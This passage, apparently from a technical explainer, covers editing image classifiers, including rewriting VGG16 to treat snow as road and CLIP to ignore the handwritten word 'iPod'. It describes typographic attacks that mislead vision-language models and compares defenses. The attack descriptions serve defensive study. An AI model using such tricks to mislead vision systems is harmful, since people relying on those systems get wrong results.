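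Some of these conflicts are visible from the list of classes. For their large test, Santurkar and colleagues excluded cases where the concept largely overlapped with the object to be recognized. For example, they did not test edits to "dog" on classes that are dog breeds, because changing a dog's whole appearance can make a terrier indistinguishable from a poodle. A user could likewise check which labels a person could still assign if all the snow looked like road.

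A person can recognize a snowmobile on asphalt, but a classifier trained almost entirely on snowmobiles in snow might not. To measure how much the classifier relies on snow, a user can alter the snow in existing test images, for instance by giving it the texture of gravel, and see how much accuracy falls in each class. Santurkar and colleagues used this method to measure the effect of restyled grass on "croquet ball". Evaluating one texture across all concepts and classes took them less than eight hours on one graphics card.

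The wrong labels in the snow photographs also help predict which classes the edit may harm. If the classifier mistakes traffic lights on snow for snowplows, it probably treats snow as evidence for "snowplow", and the edit is likely to remove some of that evidence. This matters for self-driving cars, the application that motivates the experiment, because they may well encounter snowplows in winter.

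Restyling the snow as gravel still differs from treating it as road inside the network. An edit takes about a minute, so the most direct test is to edit a copy of the classifier and compare its labels with the original's before deciding whether to use it. Corrected labels and new errors should be counted separately for each class. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so each image accounts for 2 percentage points of a class's accuracy, and someone who depends on the snowplow class should collect more photographs of snowplows. Santurkar and colleagues released their code and data, including the vehicles-on-snow case, so others can make the same counts for the original edit.

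If the test shows that accuracy on one class depends on the snow and accuracy on another improves without it, a mask won't resolve the conflict, because it only determines which locations of the exemplar go into the calculation. The new weights apply to every location in every picture. Santurkar and colleagues list confining an edit to a specific context as an open problem in *Editing a Classifier*.

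Brown and colleagues mention a possible workaround from other research on model editing, which is to keep the original model and train a separate detector that sends only the relevant inputs to an edited one. For snow, the detector could send street scenes to the edited classifier and ski slopes to the original. It would help less with snowplows, which appear on the same snowy roads as the school buses the edit is meant to fix.

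## Making CLIP ignore the written word "iPod"

Santurkar and colleagues also used rewriting to make CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, ignore the written word "iPod". CLIP labeled a teapot as an iPod when someone attached a note with that word to it. After an edit based on a single pair of pictures, it labeled the teapot correctly again.

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures, so that each picture's vector would be close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. Unlike VGG16, CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so the user writes a short description for each possible label, such as "a photo of a teapot", and CLIP chooses the description whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot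 classification because the user doesn't supply any labeled pictures.

The version of CLIP in this experiment uses a ResNet-50 to process images. It labels 59.84% of ImageNet's test images correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, compared with 75.77% for a ResNet-50 that Santurkar and colleagues trained with those labels.

### An attack with pen and paper

CLIP learned to read some words during training, probably because captions often repeat words visible in the picture. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing this. They found units in the network that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man, according to OpenAI's summary of the research. Another responds to piggy banks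 and to the text "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank.

Handwritten words can also fool CLIP. In an example that The Decoder reproduces, CLIP labeled an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note on it. Goh and colleagues called these typographic attacks. An attacker can carry one out with only pen and paper and no access to the model.

The weakness also affects models other than the first CLIP models. *SCAM* (2025), a collection of photographs of real attacks, reports that the attacks lowered the accuracy of vision-language models by 26 percentage points on average. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies the same attack on household robots, reports that SCAM's evaluation covered 99 models.

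Santurkar and colleagues reproduced the attack with a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet paper, a vase and a wine bottle. They photographed each object with a smartphone against a plain background, first on its own, then with a blank piece of paper attached, and then with "iPod" handwritten on the paper. CLIP labeled all six correctly when the paper was blank and labeled all six as iPods when the word was on it, so the word caused the errors, not the paper.

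### Mapping the word to a blank patch

Santurkar and colleagues tried two exemplars. One was the photograph of the teapot with the handwritten note. The other was a randomly chosen ImageNet picture of a can opener, onto which they pasted the word "iPod" in typed letters. They made the second picture in each pair by covering the word with a white patch.

The edited layer learns to produce the same output for the written word "iPod" as for a blank area. Santurkar and colleagues edited the last of the ResNet-50 layers that they considered, with the same number of steps and step size as for snow, and again without a mask. The edit changes only the network that processes pictures and leaves the text vectors the same, so a user can still include "iPod" among the labels, or add new labels, without repeating the edit.

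Both versions of the edit corrected all six errors. The table shows the labels for the attacked photographs after rewriting and after the two kinds of fine-tuning, with the teapot as the only exemplar.

| Object with the "iPod" note | Rewriting | Global fine-tuning | Local fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot (used for the edit) | Teapot | Teapot | Teapot |
| Mug | Mug | Mug | iPod |
| Flower pot | Flower pot | Flower pot | Flower pot |
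| Toilet paper | Toilet paper | Toilet paper | iPod |
| Vase | Vase | Teapot | iPod |
| Wine bottle | Wine bottle | Wine bottle | Wine bottle |

All three methods used the teapot photograph, so only the other five objects test whether the correction generalizes. CLIP classified all five correctly after rewriting, four after global fine-tuning, and two after local fine-tuning. The can-opener version of the edit is a slightly better test because it used none of the six objects.

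Fine-tuning worked better here than it did for snow. One likely reason is that CLIP mislabeled the attacked teapot, so training on the label "teapot" had a mistake to correct. But a model can also get that label right by treating the word "iPod" as evidence for "teapot". The vase misclassified as a teapot suggests that global fine-tuning taught the model to do this to some extent.

Global fine-tuning also made CLIP significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures of iPods. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that it may have corrected many of the errors by shifting the model's general preference for some classes over others. If the score for "iPod" falls for every picture, the model labels a mug with a note on it correctly but misses more real iPods. They report that rewriting did not substantially reduce accuracy on clean pictures. Their bar chart of accuracy on all classes and on iPods has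 no printed values, so exact losses can't be given for either method. They also found global fine-tuning less reliable, because it corrected the errors only with certain settings.

Six photographs are a very small test. An edit that failed on a third of all such photographs would still get all six right about 9% of the time. The photographs also share a plain background and a single word, so they provide little evidence of whether the edit would work on a crumpled note in a cluttered kitchen.

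### One word or all writing?

The edit might have affected only one person's handwriting, the word "iPod" in any writing, or all written words. The can-opener result rules out the first, because an edit computed from typed letters also worked on handwritten ones.

In a later test, described in *QuISE* (2026), the meaning of misleading text was also the main cause of errors, rather than the style of its letters. The test used two models that answer questions about pictures, and 600 pictures containing misleading text, each paired with a question. Some changes kept the text's meaning but altered its appearance, for example by blurring it, rotating it or using another font. Others altered or removed the meaning, for example by replacing "pen" with "object" or covering the text with the background color.

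The iPod experiment did not test whether the edit affects other words, because Santurkar and colleagues used the same word in the exemplar and in all six test photographs. Someone could test this by writing "pizza" on the paper and showing the new photographs to the edited model.

Whether the edit also makes the model ignore the written word "pizza" depends on how closely the key for "pizza" matches the key for "iPod". If both keys mostly encode "letters on paper", the model would ignore both words. If the key for "iPod" mostly encodes the idea of an iPod, the word "pizza" would still fool the model, but the edit might also make it ignore real iPods. The second case is plausible because the units that Goh and colleagues found respond to both words and things. However, the edited model still recognized clean pictures of iPods about as well as before, so the keys for the word and the device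 are probably different enough for the edit to affect the word without affecting the device.

An edit that covers only one word gives little protection against a deliberate attack, because the attacker can write a different word. Repeating the edit for every class name would still leave the model open to attack. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* shows that logos and words that don't match any class name can also mislead these models. Some combinations succeeded in 100% of cases, and attacks found on one model were up to 90% effective on others. A one-word edit is better suited to an accidental problem, such as a brand name that appears on many unrelated products.

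### Training on many wrong words

In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tried to make CLIP ignore misleading text in general. They added the names of wrong classes as text to photographs of scenes, then fine-tuned CLIP to give the correct labels. Fine-tuning on one teapot can teach a model that "iPod" means "teapot". When many different words appear on many different scenes, the model can't rely on a rule like that and does better by ignoring the text.

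To limit the damage to other tasks, Ilharco and colleagues mixed the weights from before and after fine-tuning, much as Brown and colleagues later did with the snow edit:

new weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

They chose α by measuring accuracy on separate pictures for both the task they wanted to improve and one on which they wanted to preserve accuracy, such as ImageNet.

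They then tested the model on 110 photographs of real objects with notes attached, all from classes that were not in the fine-tuning data. The accuracy of a large CLIP model rose by 41 percentage points, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. This is much stronger evidence of generalization than the iPod experiment, since it involves more photographs and new classes. But their method takes far more data than rewriting, which needed only one pair of pictures. Their standard setup uses 2,000 training steps with 128 pictures each.

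The large model was a vision transformer, a different type of network from the ResNet-50 in the iPod experiment. On other tasks, Ilharco and colleagues found that mixing weights worked less well for residual networks than for vision transformers of similar size. They also found that larger models were more vulnerable to typographic attacks but easier to correct. *SCAM* found no noticeable relation between a model's size and its loss of accuracy, so the link between size and vulnerability may not hold for a wider range of models.

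### Switching off the parts that read

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each patch as a vector. Components called attention heads pass information between these vectors and to an extra vector, the class token, which CLIP uses as its summary of the whole picture. If only a few heads carry information about written words to this summary, an engineer can switch them off without further training.

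Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, looked for such components in three steps.

1. Set a random selection of components to zero and record how far the score of the correct label exceeds that of the best wrong label. Repeat this many times for each picture.
2. Use linear regression to estimate how much each component helps or hurts on that picture.
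3. Compare the estimates for attacked and clean pictures, and switch off the components that hurt most on the attacked ones relative to the clean ones.

The components here are single rows of the model's weight matrices. Shah and colleagues switched off 300 of them, or 0.4%, based on 15 pairs of pictures with and without computer-generated text. Accuracy on other pictures with such text rose from 51% to 89%. On photographs with real notes, it rose from 54% to 86%, although the 15 pairs contained no real notes. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 95%.

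The attacks used several words, including "taxi", "twitter" and "EU", so the edit works against more than one word. Shah and colleagues tested it on new pictures, but the same words may have appeared in the 15 pairs. If so, the result would not show how well the edit works on new words. The method also requires running the model many times. For another vision transformer, trained on ImageNet, they used 200,000 random selections of components.

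Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, switched off whole attention heads instead. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to that area. They then switched heads off one at a time, starting with those that attended most to the text. They left a head off only if that improved accuracy on attacked pictures, and they stopped before accuracy on clean pictures fell by a full percentage point. In the models they tested, at most 10.1% of the heads stayed off.

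The results varied between sets of photographs. On a set from the same collection of household objects that Shah and colleagues used, the smallest model improved from 53.89% to 85.00%, which is close to their result, but a larger model gained only 10 points. Hufe and colleagues compared this larger model with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and inserts a learned token before each class name.

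| Test pictures | Unchanged CLIP | Defense-Prefix | Heads switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100, real attacks | 54.40% | 62.20% | 71.00% |
| Household objects, real attacks | 50.56% | 82.78% | 60.56% |
| Photographs from Ilharco and colleagues, real attacks | 61.81% | 71.82% | 76.36% |
| Food, no attack | 90.48% | 89.83% | 89.31% |
| Aircraft, no attack | 36.36% | 32.94% | 34.62% |

Neither method was better on every set. On the photographs from Ilharco and colleagues, switching off heads gained about 15 points, compared with 41 for their own method. The two gains aren't directly comparable because they come from different CLIP models. The model that gained 41 points must have started at 59% or lower, below where the model in the table started.

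Hufe and colleagues need to know where the text is to rank the heads, and they need labeled pictures to decide which to switch off. Liu, Ye and colleagues find suitable heads without such labels in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026). They draw random directions in each head's output, keep those that respond mainly to written text, and stop the class token from collecting information from the patches through the heads where they found them. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues test a related method on five versions of CLIP and four sets of attacks. It improved results under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered general accuracy by at most 1%.

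### When the text is useful

These later methods aim to reduce the influence of writing in general, which helps against an attacker but is a drawback when the text contains the answer. For example, a classifier that ignores writing can't distinguish two medicine boxes that have the same shape and color and differ only in the name printed on them.

The heads that Hufe and colleagues switch off don't seem to distinguish harmful text from other text. In one model, they found that the head that attended most to text also became active for watermarks and copyright notices in ordinary pictures. Switching off such a head would therefore also remove information from shop signs and road signs.

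The small losses in accuracy on clean pictures are a poor measure of how much the edit harms the model's ability to read. Most ImageNet labels describe objects people can recognize without reading, so a model could lose much of that ability and still score almost as well. A better test would use pictures whose correct label depends on the text, such as identical bottles with different names on them.

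Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text. One example is diagnosing skin cancer from photographs, which normally contain no text that the model needs. Added text lowered the accuracy of a medical model based on CLIP by up to 22%, and switching off heads raised accuracy under attack by up to 19.3%.

The choice is harder for assistants that answer questions about pictures, since people often ask them what a sign or label says. Many of these assistants use CLIP's patch vectors as well as the class token, so text can still affect their answers when an edit protects only the class token. For these systems, Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore set the whole output of the selected heads to zero. This improved answers on attacked pictures, but it also removes information that the assistant might need to answer questions about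 the text.

*QuISE* instead changes the text in the picture before the model receives it, so the model can still read. The defense then has to select which words to change. If someone asks for the name on a medicine box, for example, replacing that name would remove the answer.

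## Wooden wheels and snowy grass: a large test of generalization

The snow edit and the iPod edit both corrected real mistakes, but the first was tested on only about 130 photographs and the second on six. To find out how often rewriting works, Santurkar and colleagues needed many more concepts and pictures than they could collect by hand, so they altered existing photographs from ImageNet and from Places365, a collection of labeled pictures of 365 kinds of scene, such as hotel rooms and heliports. In one set every wheel is wooden, and in another snow replaces the grass.

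### Giving a wheel a wooden surface

For each alteration, a segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to a concept, such as "wheel", and a second program then repaints those pixels.

Santurkar and colleagues used two segmentation models. One was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, and recognizes 182 concepts, including backgrounds such as grass, road and sky. The other was trained on LVIS, which has finer categories, and recognizes 1,230, including wheels and trousers. They assigned a pixel to a concept only if the model's probability for that concept met a threshold. After looking at the results, they set the threshold at 0.80 for the COCO model and 0.15 for the LVIS model. They counted a concept as present if it covered at least 100 pixels, or 0.2% of an ImageNet picture.

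The repainting uses style transfer, in which a network gives one picture the colors and textures of another. It draws on 14 styles, with three pictures for each, so there are three versions of "wooden". The editing tests use eight of these styles: black and white, floral, fall colors, furry, graffiti, gravel, snow and wooden.

Style transfer largely preserves shapes. A repainted wheel is still round and still under the car, so these pictures test whether a classifier can handle an unusual material or color. They don't test unusual shapes, such as a wheel with a flat tire.

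### Finding rules by repainting

The altered pictures can also reveal a classifier's prediction rules before anyone edits it. Researchers repaint a concept in every test picture that contains it and measure how much accuracy falls in each class. Santurkar and colleagues did this with grass to compare croquet balls and collies. If accuracy falls much more in one class than in another, the classifier probably relies more on the concept's appearance to recognize the first class.

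The comparison between classes matters because style transfer can leave unnatural edges and patterns. If these artifacts alone confused the classifier, its accuracy should fall in every class. But a class whose accuracy holds may still depend on the concept, because the classifier might use the repainted area's position and outline, which don't change.

Two networks can learn different rules from the same photographs. Repainting trees lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on "three-toed sloth" by more than 30%, but lowered VGG16's by less than 5%. Across concepts, graffiti and fall colors caused more mistakes than wooden or metallic surfaces, so a test with only wooden textures could miss a rule that would show up with graffiti.

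Mistakes by the segmentation model can affect the results too. For "tench", a kind of fish, the concepts that lowered VGG16's accuracy were person, banana, bird and fish. "Person" is plausible if many of the photographs show an angler holding the catch. The bananas are presumably fish that the segmentation model mislabeled.

### One piece of wood for the edit, two for the test

An edit can correct mistakes only if the altered concept causes them. Santurkar and colleagues therefore kept concepts that affected at least three classes, appeared in at least 20% of each class's test pictures, and, when altered, lowered accuracy on those pictures by at least 15%. Their breakdown for VGG16 on ImageNet covers 17 concepts from the first segmentation model, including grass, road, sea and table, and six from the second, including wheel, plate and trousers.

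Each edit dealt with one concept and one style, such as wheels and wood. One of the three wooden textures was picked at random to make the exemplars, and the other two were kept for testing. Each edit used either three or ten exemplars, all from a single target class. The exemplars and the test pictures came from the standard test sets, so the networks had not seen these photographs in training.

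For an edit based on cars with wooden wheels, this gives four separate tests:

| Test pictures | What a good result would show |
|---|---|
| Other cars, same wood | The edit works on new photographs of the target class |
| Other cars, different wood | It also works on another version of the material |
| Scooters and trucks, same wood | It also works on non-target classes |
| Scooters and trucks, different wood | It works when both the class and the wood are new |

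The tests used a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a VGG16 and a smaller ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The Places365 networks label about 54% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with about 75% for the ImageNet networks.

They score each edit by the share of errors corrected, separately for the target class and for the others. Suppose an edit reduces the mistakes on cars from 10 to 4 but raises the mistakes on scooters and trucks from 20 to 26. The scores are 60% for cars and −30% for the other classes, although the total is still 30 mistakes. The score can't rise above 100%, but it has no lower limit. If an edit raises the mistakes from 5 to 15, its score is −200%.

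The score for a single combination of concept and style is unreliable because it is based on only a few mistakes. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so at most about 30 remain after setting aside ten exemplars and the pictures used to choose settings. If the wooden wheels lower accuracy by 15%, the classifier makes four or five mistakes on these pictures, and correcting one changes the target-class score by 20 to 25 points. Santurkar and colleagues therefore report averages over many combinations.

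### The edit reaches scooters, and fine-tuning does not

Rewriting and fine-tuning both corrected errors on new pictures of the target class, even when the texture differed from the one in the exemplars. Rewriting also corrected errors on non-target classes, but the improvements from fine-tuning did not seem to carry over to them. The pattern was the same with three exemplars and with ten.

The wooden wheels were meant to reveal this difference. Fine-tuning can learn the shortcut of treating wood as a sign of "car", while rewriting doesn't use the label.

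The improvement on non-target classes is still much smaller than on the target class. Santurkar and colleagues plot their averages without printing the values, so the figures here are rough estimates from the plots' scales. For VGG16 on ImageNet, with concepts from the first segmentation model, the averages for the target class range from about 35% to 75% when the texture is the one in the exemplars. For non-target classes, the highest average is about 25% with that texture and about 20% with the others. The corresponding figures for ResNet-50 are about 20% and a little over 12%. A wheel edit based on cars would therefore leave most of the errors on scooters and trucks uncorrected.

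Results also vary widely between concepts. In a chart that breaks down the VGG16 results by concept, with ten exemplars, the scale for non-target classes runs from about −60% to 40%. The chart covers both rewriting and local fine-tuning, so the lowest values may all belong to fine-tuning. Even so, an average over concepts is a poor guide to the result for a particular concept.

### Snow on grass, picture by picture

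The share of errors corrected combines the mistakes an edit fixes with the new ones it causes. Santurkar and colleagues count the two separately for one pair. The exemplars were photographs of English springer spaniels on grass and copies with snow in place of the grass. The edit was meant to make VGG16 process snow-covered grass as ordinary grass.

| Result on test pictures with snow-covered grass | Rewriting | Fine-tuning |
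|---|---|---|
| Mistake corrected | 32.89% | 3.12% |
| No change | 59.87% | 85.63% |
| New mistake | 7.24% | 11.25% |

Rewriting corrected more than four mistakes for every new one, while fine-tuning caused more than three new mistakes for every correction.

These percentages apparently leave out pictures that VGG16 labeled correctly both before and after the edit. All four printed examples of "no change" are pictures it mislabeled both times. The smallest totals that fit the percentages are 152 pictures for rewriting and 160 for fine-tuning. The totals may differ because each combines nearly the same set of old mistakes with the new ones that method caused. On this reading, rewriting corrected 50 of 141 mistakes and caused 11, for a score of about 28%. Fine-tuning corrected 5 of 142 and caused 18, for a score of about −9%.

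One of the corrected pictures shows a croquet ball, which VGG16 had labeled an acorn when the grass was snowy. If VGG16 uses grass as evidence for "croquet ball", the edit helped by passing that evidence on to the later layers. The edit also corrected the label of a megalith, which VGG16 had mistaken for a breakwater. After the edit, VGG16 still mistook a dhole, a wild dog from Asia, for a dingo. It also made new mistakes, such as labeling a worm fence a picket fence and a unicycle a mountain bike.

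Fine-tuning made VGG16 label a croquet ball a maraca. The two printed images that fine-tuning corrected both show dogs, a Scotch terrier and a miniature schnauzer, and all the exemplars were dogs. Fine-tuning may have mainly taught the network to associate snow with dogs, although two selected pictures are weak evidence of this.

Fine-tuning may also have had little to correct, as with the police van, because VGG16 had already labeled four of the five printed springers on snow correctly.

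### Which parts of the method matter

Santurkar and colleagues also varied one part of the method at a time to see how the results changed. They could do this more easily than Bau and colleagues, because counting labels doesn't require people to judge generated pictures.

To test how the choice of layer affects the results, they edited different layers of VGG16 with ten exemplars, using snow and graffiti as the styles. Rewriting corrected more errors when applied to later layers, on both the target class and other classes. Local fine-tuning also improved on the target class in later layers and worked best in the second-to-last one, but its results on other classes seemed to get worse.

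They don't explain this difference, but the two methods use the layer in different ways. Kim and colleagues had found that networks separate objects more easily in later layers, so a key there may single out a wheel better. Later layers are also closer to the label, which may make it easier for fine-tuning to connect the new texture to the target class without improving how the network processes wheels.

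More exemplars generally helped rewriting on both the target class and the other classes. They helped fine-tuning less consistently, and only on the target class. With fine-tuning, the model can still learn the shortcut from wood to "car", however many cars are added. For rewriting, several cars make it easier to separate the wheel's key from the details of one particular car, as marking several domes did in the church generator.

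When Santurkar and colleagues let the update have any rank instead of restricting it to rank one, the edit corrected significantly fewer errors in both the target class and the other classes. They conclude that the restriction is needed to prevent overfitting, in which the model fits details of the few exemplars that don't recur in other pictures. Without the restriction, many different updates would fit the three example cars. Brown and colleagues attribute much of rewriting's benefit to the low rank alone. Rank-one updates are still used for classifiers, for example in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026).

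Santurkar and colleagues got better results when they removed the mask and used the whole image. They suggest that this usefully limits the change to the weights, because the unaltered parts of the picture, such as the car's doors and windows, serve as examples of what the layer should preserve.

This result also simplifies the method, because a person who edits without a mask still needs the two pictures but doesn't have to mark where the wheel is.

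### Settings that a user could not have chosen

Each edit requires choosing a layer, a number of steps and a step size. Santurkar and colleagues tried 20 settings for VGG16 (five combinations of steps and step size in each of four layers) and 15 for ResNet-50. For each concept and style, they set aside 30% of the pictures containing the concept, repainted them with the same texture as the exemplars, and chose the setting that worked best on these pictures. They then tested the edit on the other 70%.

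Keeping the two groups apart prevents the researchers from choosing a setting that happens to suit the test pictures. But the 30% used to choose settings includes non-target classes. For the wheel edit, they would have chosen the settings partly by counting mistakes on scooters and trucks with wooden wheels. An engineer who has only one altered car can't do that, so the published scores may be higher than that engineer would get.

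The procedure gave fine-tuning the same help, so it doesn't explain why rewriting did better. But an engineer who had these extra pictures could also train on them. Fine-tuning on cars, scooters and trucks with wooden wheels would make the network much less likely to associate wood with "car". The comparison shows which method generalizes better from a single class, but not which makes the best use of all the pictures.

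How much the settings matter probably depends on the model and the method. When Brown and colleagues edited classifiers with their own implementation, the step sizes that worked ranged from 0.00001 for some fine-tuning to 100 for some rank-restricted edits. These aren't directly comparable with the step sizes of Santurkar and colleagues, who used a different optimization method. The results of rewriting also varied with the random starting point, so Brown and colleagues repeated each edit about ten times and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

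The snow edit is evidence that such tuning is sometimes unnecessary. It used a single setting that had worked consistently well on the artificial pictures, and still improved accuracy on real photographs. An engineer with a VGG16 trained on ImageNet could copy that setting. For another network or another kind of picture, the engineer would first have to find a setting that works.

### Classes and edits left out of the score

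Santurkar and colleagues removed some combinations by hand, including "dog" for dog breeds, "bird" for "parrot" and "person" for "suit". Removing them is reasonable if the aim is to compare methods.

The classes removed from the score still matter to someone who wants to use an edit, though, because the new weights apply to all classes. If an edit to "person" made the classifier worse at recognizing altered suits, the share of errors corrected wouldn't show it. Damage to ordinary pictures of suits would lower the overall accuracy only slightly.

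They also skipped an edit if every setting lowered overall accuracy by more than the limit. This is a sensible precaution, but it affects what the averages mean. Counting a skipped edit as correcting 0% of the errors lowers the average, while leaving it out makes the average describe only the edits that passed. Either way, the score leaves out the damage the skipped edits would have done. Someone choosing a method would also want to know how many edits were skipped for each one.

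Brown and colleagues reused the pictures but selected them differently. They combined 17 concepts with eight styles into 136 editing tasks and removed no classes by hand. They took ten training pictures from every class with at least 20 suitable pictures, so every class in their test also appeared among the exemplars. They acknowledge that this makes the task easier in some sense. Their test can measure how well an edit trained on scooters works on new pictures of scooters, but not whether an edit trained on cars also works on scooters. They leave open whether their low-rank method would generalize to classes absent from the exemplars.

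### Real wood and painted wood

The same two programs made the exemplars and the test pictures, so an edit may partly correct for flaws those programs introduce. For example, if the style transfer network left a faint grid pattern wherever it repainted a picture, an edit could correct errors partly by making the layer ignore the grid. It would then score well on repainted scooters without helping much with real wooden wheels. Testing on two new wooden textures doesn't rule this out, because the same network painted them.

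Segmentation mistakes could have a similar effect. If the segmentation model consistently marks part of the car's body as "wheel", the exemplars and the test pictures will both have wood in the same wrong place.

The photographs of vehicles on snow are the best available check for whether the effect of rewriting comes from artifacts, since no program altered them. Rewriting the classifier using an artificial picture improved its accuracy on these photographs, so the effect can't come entirely from artifacts. But the photographs cover only one concept and one style, and there are no matching real photographs for the other combinations of wood, fur, gravel and graffiti with wheels, tables and trees.

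A larger set of photographs could answer this. An engineer could compute an edit from repainted wheels and test it on photographs of real wooden wheels on a range of vehicles. The hard part would be finding the photographs. The exemplars would be easy to prepare because Santurkar and colleagues released the segmentations, the texture pictures and the program that applies the textures, which also accepts a user's own.

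### What 125 mistakes can hide

The accuracy limit allows 125 extra mistakes on ImageNet, which is about half the number of test pictures that contain snow. If an edit to snow caused all 125 mistakes on those pictures and changed nothing else, accuracy on them would fall from 92% to 41%, and the edit would still pass.

The snow edit did not do this; its net loss was three pictures. For the other edits, though, the overall limit can't show whether a loss is spread over many classes or concentrated where the concept matters. The edits also used a substantial part of the allowed loss. In the test that varied the number of exemplars, average accuracy fell from 73.70% to around 73.5–73.6% after editing or local fine-tuning, which is roughly 40 to 90 extra mistakes per edit.

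Santurkar and colleagues also plot how many errors each method corrects under stricter and looser limits on lost accuracy. The plots help in choosing how much loss to accept, but they don't show where it occurs. A more informative limit would apply separately to the ordinary pictures that contain the altered texture. For an edit to snow-covered grass, these are the pictures with real snow, which the segmentation model can find, but for graffiti or fur, someone might have to search by hand.

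Another weakness of overall accuracy is that corrections cancel new mistakes. Suppose an edit makes 300 correct labels wrong and 200 wrong labels correct. That changes 500 labels, but accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, which is within the limit. The edit may also have replaced some wrong labels with other wrong ones, which doesn't affect accuracy.

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) measures these changes directly. In one of its tasks, the editor must change a classifier's weights to move a visual concept from one class to another. One part of the score is the share of new examples of the concept that receive the new label. The other is the share of unrelated examples whose predictions stay the same, whether or not they were correct. Measuring this second share requires no correct labels, but it would count all 500 changes in the example above, including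 the 200 improvements, so an engineer would still need correct labels to tell which changes did harm.

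## Blurred and redrawn images: side effects of editing under distribution shift

Santurkar and colleagues measured the damage from their edits on ImageNet's ordinary test photographs, which closely resemble the training photographs. A classifier in everyday use also receives blurred, dark or heavily compressed pictures, and sometimes drawings. Researchers call such a difference between training images and later ones a distribution shift. An edit could leave accuracy on sharp photographs almost unchanged but lower it by several points on blurred ones, and a limit based on the ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the loss.

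Brown and colleagues looked for such losses in VGG16, a vision transformer and CLIP. They reused the photographs of vehicles on snow and the repainted pictures, such as cars with wooden wheels. Every editing method they tried made the models less robust, meaning that their accuracy held up less well under a distribution shift.

### Two kinds of loss

An edit can make the classifier less robust overall, or the edit itself can stop working when the images change. Brown and colleagues measured each effect with a separate penalty.

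The original-task penalty is how much the edit changes accuracy on shifted ImageNet pictures. If a classifier labels 40% of a set of blurred photographs correctly before an edit and 38% after it, the edit has lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points.

The editing-task penalty is how much of an edit's effect is lost when its test pictures are corrupted, for example by blurring photographs of vehicles on snow. Blur also makes the unedited classifier less accurate, so the edited classifier's total drop in accuracy overstates the penalty. Suppose an edit raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on sharp snow photographs, and from 35% to 43% on blurred copies. The edited classifier is 27 points less accurate on the blurred copies, but 15 of those points would have been lost without the edit. The penalty is the remaining 12 points, because the gain from the edit shrinks from 20 points to 8.

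A method can do well on one penalty and badly on the other. An edit that affects only crisp, bright snow would do little harm to other blurred pictures, but it would fail on blurred snow. If an edit instead affects every pale surface, it might work on blurred snow but damage many unrelated pictures.

### Noise, drawings and difficult photographs

For the original-task penalty, Brown and colleagues used three public sets of test pictures based on ImageNet's classes.

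ImageNet-C consists of the ordinary test photographs, corrupted by a program in 15 ways, such as adding noise, blur, fog or compression artifacts. Each corruption has five levels of severity, for a total of 3.75 million pictures. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 pictures of objects in other forms, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery and toys. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that its creators selected because a ResNet-50 had mislabeled them. The last two sets each cover 200 of ImageNet's classes.

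Blur removes fine detail but keeps the layout of a photograph, while a cartoon may keep only the outline of an object. The three sets therefore test whether an edit has damaged the classifier's use of different kinds of visual evidence. ImageNet-A is probably the least informative for VGG16, because this older network misclassifies most of the photographs even before an edit, so its accuracy can't fall much further. CLIP recognizes more of them, so a drop in accuracy would be easier to see.

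Some of the shifts also overlap with the edits. Falling snow is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-R includes graffiti, one of the styles in the repainted pictures. Making a classifier treat snow as road could affect photographs with falling snow unusually strongly. If accuracy on those photographs fell by 15 points and didn't change for the other 14 corruptions, the average would fall by only one point. Anyone planning to use an edit should therefore check accuracy on each corruption separately, especially those that resemble the edited concept.

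### Less freedom, smaller losses

How much robustness a model lost depended on the editing method and the layer edited. Rewriting a layer reduced performance on the original task less than training the same layer without restrictions. In *Robustness of edited neural networks*, an earlier version of the research presented for a 2023 workshop, Brown and colleagues concluded that more constrained methods, which modify less of the model, preserved robustness best.

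A small drop in accuracy isn't enough to recommend a method, because an edit that changes nothing causes no drop. If rewriting lowers accuracy on blurred pictures by 1 point and unrestricted training lowers it by 3, rewriting is clearly better only if it corrects about as many errors. A fair comparison holds the number of corrected errors constant or reports it alongside the drop in accuracy.

The update formula suggests one reason even rewriting can reduce robustness. The matrix C, which limits the disturbance to existing keys, comes from ordinary pictures. Blurred pictures and drawings produce different keys, which C doesn't take into account.

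In the earlier example with two features, the edit targeted the key (1,0), and any other key received a share of the change equal to its first entry minus half its second. An object with the key (1,1) received only half the change because of its second feature. If blur weakens that feature so that the key becomes (1,0.4), the object receives 80% of the change. If blur removes the feature completely, the key is identical to the edited one and the object receives the full change.

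The same arithmetic can weaken the edit itself. Noise might add some of the second feature to a picture of the edited concept, changing its key from (1,0) to (1,0.4), and the picture would then receive only 80% of the change. The layer now has the same key for a blurred object that it should leave alone and a noisy example that it should change, so no update to its weights can treat the two differently at that location.

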